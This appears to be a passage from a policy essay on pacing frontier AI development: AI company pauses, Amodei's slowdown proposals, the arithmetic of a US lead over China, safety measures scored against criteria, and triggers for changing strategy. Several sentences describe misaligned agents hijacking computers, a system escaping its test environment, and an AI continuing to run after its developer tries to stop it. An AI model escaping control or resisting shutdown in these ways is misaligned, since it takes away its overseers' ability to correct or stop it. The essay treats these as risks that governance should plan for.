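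Some slowing had already happened without an agreement. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Such delays mainly affect customers, because a company can keep developing a model it hasn't released. OpenAI also paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack. One kind of training stopped for two weeks, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

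That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

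Amodei's best argument is that today's models offer a lot of evidence about how AI goes wrong, and developers need time to use it. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He also warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and some readers dismissed his essay as marketing. His financial interest is a reason to check his claims, but Pachocki and many employees of rival companies shared the concern.

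Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal and that President Trump rejected it. Trump refused to slow AI down, and Truthdig's critical article *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) says that treating American technological primacy as essential to security lets the administration call a slowdown strategically dangerous. The best argument for Trump's position is that American companies can't bind Chinese companies to a slowdown, and that the United States might never recover a lost lead if AI speeds up its own development.

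Slowing down also has drawbacks unrelated to China. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and slower medical progress would put other families in the same position. *Against racing to AGI* also concedes that safety research may need more capable models, both to study and to help with the work. A pause that stopped developers from building such models could delay progress on safety as well as the danger.

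Beijing, like Trump, did not welcome Amodei's proposal. According to Alberto, the Chinese response called it a "Cold War playbook", and Global Times said it aimed to exclude China from global AI governance. This reaction was predictable, because Amodei had called for tighter limits on chips going to China alongside eventual coordination.

### How much time a lead can buy

A simple calculation tests the claim that a pause helps China. Suppose Chinese companies are seven months behind and continue at full speed while American companies drop to half speed. The Chinese companies catch up after 14 months. By then the American companies have made seven months' worth of progress, so they reach that level seven months later than they otherwise would have. The delay is also seven months if they slow only a little or stop completely. A country that slows down alone and wants to stay ahead can therefore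 gain no more time than the length of its lead.

Amodei's "extra year or two" is longer than seven months, so his plan requires slower Chinese progress as well. Better security and chip controls might help. Slower American progress would also leave Chinese companies less to copy. If that slowed them to three-quarters speed (another invented figure), China would catch up after 28 months and the delay would be 14 months.

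The dispute reopened on November 30, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without people), and pacing the frontier. He complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that good work will make AI turn out well.

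Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to avoid losing. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows.

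If Lifland is right about the years, the calculation supports his view that an agreement is needed. It doesn't show that a long pause should come first, since China could let the United States use up its lead while the talks dragged on. A short pause carries much less risk. Two weeks would use up at most a fifteenth of a seven-month lead, so the argument about China is a poor reason to keep running a system that has just escaped its test environment. Washington could also offer a longer pause with a fixed end date and extend it only if Beijing took a step that American intelligence could check.

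A prohibition would need even more trust. The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 calls for one, and its signers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. No leader of an AI company had signed it that month, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. A prohibition is the right aim if the extinction doctrine is correct, but nobody can yet enforce one against a country that hides its chips.

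### Testing measures that should pay off anyway

Some measures are worth taking whichever strategy the United States chooses. Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, make 23 recommendations in seven areas: transparency, state capacity, risk management, verification, resilience, competition with China, and diplomacy. Three of their five criteria concern cost, the spread of existing AI, and fairness to cautious companies and countries. The other two are that a measure should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and shouldn't create a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse.

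The first two measures in the table are the Institute's first two recommendations. The other three are examples chosen to test the areas of resilience, verification and competition with China.

| Measure | Narrow target | Spread of AI | Cheap if danger never comes | Fair to the cautious | Hard to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies voluntarily publish data on automated research | Pass | Pass | Pass | Doubtful | Pass |
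| A law requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers | Pass | Pass | Pass | Mostly | Mostly |
| Government funds disease detection and vaccine capacity | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Government funds research on chips that record their use | Pass | Pass | Mostly | Pass | Doubtful |
| Government tightens controls on chipmaking machines | Fail | Fail in China | Doubtful | Doubtful | Mostly |

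Voluntary publication could reward companies that read what their competitors publish but publish nothing themselves. Fist and colleagues reply that leading companies in both countries probably already understand most of the industry-wide technical measures. But Fist and colleagues also oppose legally requiring companies to publish this kind of information, so a secretive company would face no penalty.

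A reporting law is fairer because it applies to everyone. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether they involved internal use. But a company with good monitoring will find more incidents and look worse than a careless one. Regulators can reduce this problem by keeping early reports confidential and penalizing companies that fail to monitor for incidents.

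Vaccine capacity meets every criterion partly because it doesn't regulate AI. It also does nothing about decisive weapons. A measure that meets the criteria is unlikely to do harm, but a list of such measures could still leave the worst dangers untouched. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues more broadly for resilience by counting a country's gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. To use invented figures, a country that gains 100 and loses 40 does worse than one that gains 80 and loses 10.

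Research on chips that keep records costs little compared with what companies spend on chips, and it might help trace smuggled chips even without a treaty. A government could also use the records to watch lawful customers, so researchers should limit from the start what the chips reveal.

Controls on chipmaking machines are poorly targeted because they restrict Chinese hospitals and factories as well as dangerous AI projects. They may still be a good policy, since a longer lead over China would give the United States more time and more leverage in negotiations. But as with other chip controls, their value depends on AGI arriving soon. Of the five measures, the reporting law should come first because officials need the information it provides to judge when to change strategy.

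### What should change the strategy

Hedging makes sense only if the government can stop hedging when the evidence changes. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Matan Chorev and Joel Predd recall that the September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. Leaders could foresee many of the forces behind such shocks but mostly didn't plan for their worst forms.

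Fist and colleagues want to apply this lesson to pacing. The government would first set a threshold at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed it would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm, which is a good reason to settle the threshold before anyone needs it.

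Other evidence should lead to different changes:

- If an AI system keeps running on outside computers after its developer tries to stop it, the government should seek an immediate pause for similar systems and contact Beijing.
- If AI repeatedly defeats competent defenders on several different networks at once, the military should speed up dispersal and backup communications.
- If a new trial shows that current models help novices complete the laboratory work, more money should go to DNA screening and public health, and developers should withhold the weights of comparable models.
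- If China's best private models come within about two months of America's, a slowdown by the United States alone is no longer affordable, and a mutual one becomes more urgent.
- If both countries pass several years of accurate chip counts, a cap on training becomes worth negotiating.
- If AI stops speeding up research for a year or more, the government should reconsider expensive measures that it justified by a short timeline.

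Officials also need to allow for false alarms. Suppose an agency checks six indicators every month and each check has a 2% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 77% (1 − 0.98⁷²). A single alarm should therefore start a review due within days, and a large change of strategy should require confirmation from a second source. Staff should take small, reversible steps, such as pausing one test, while the review is under way.
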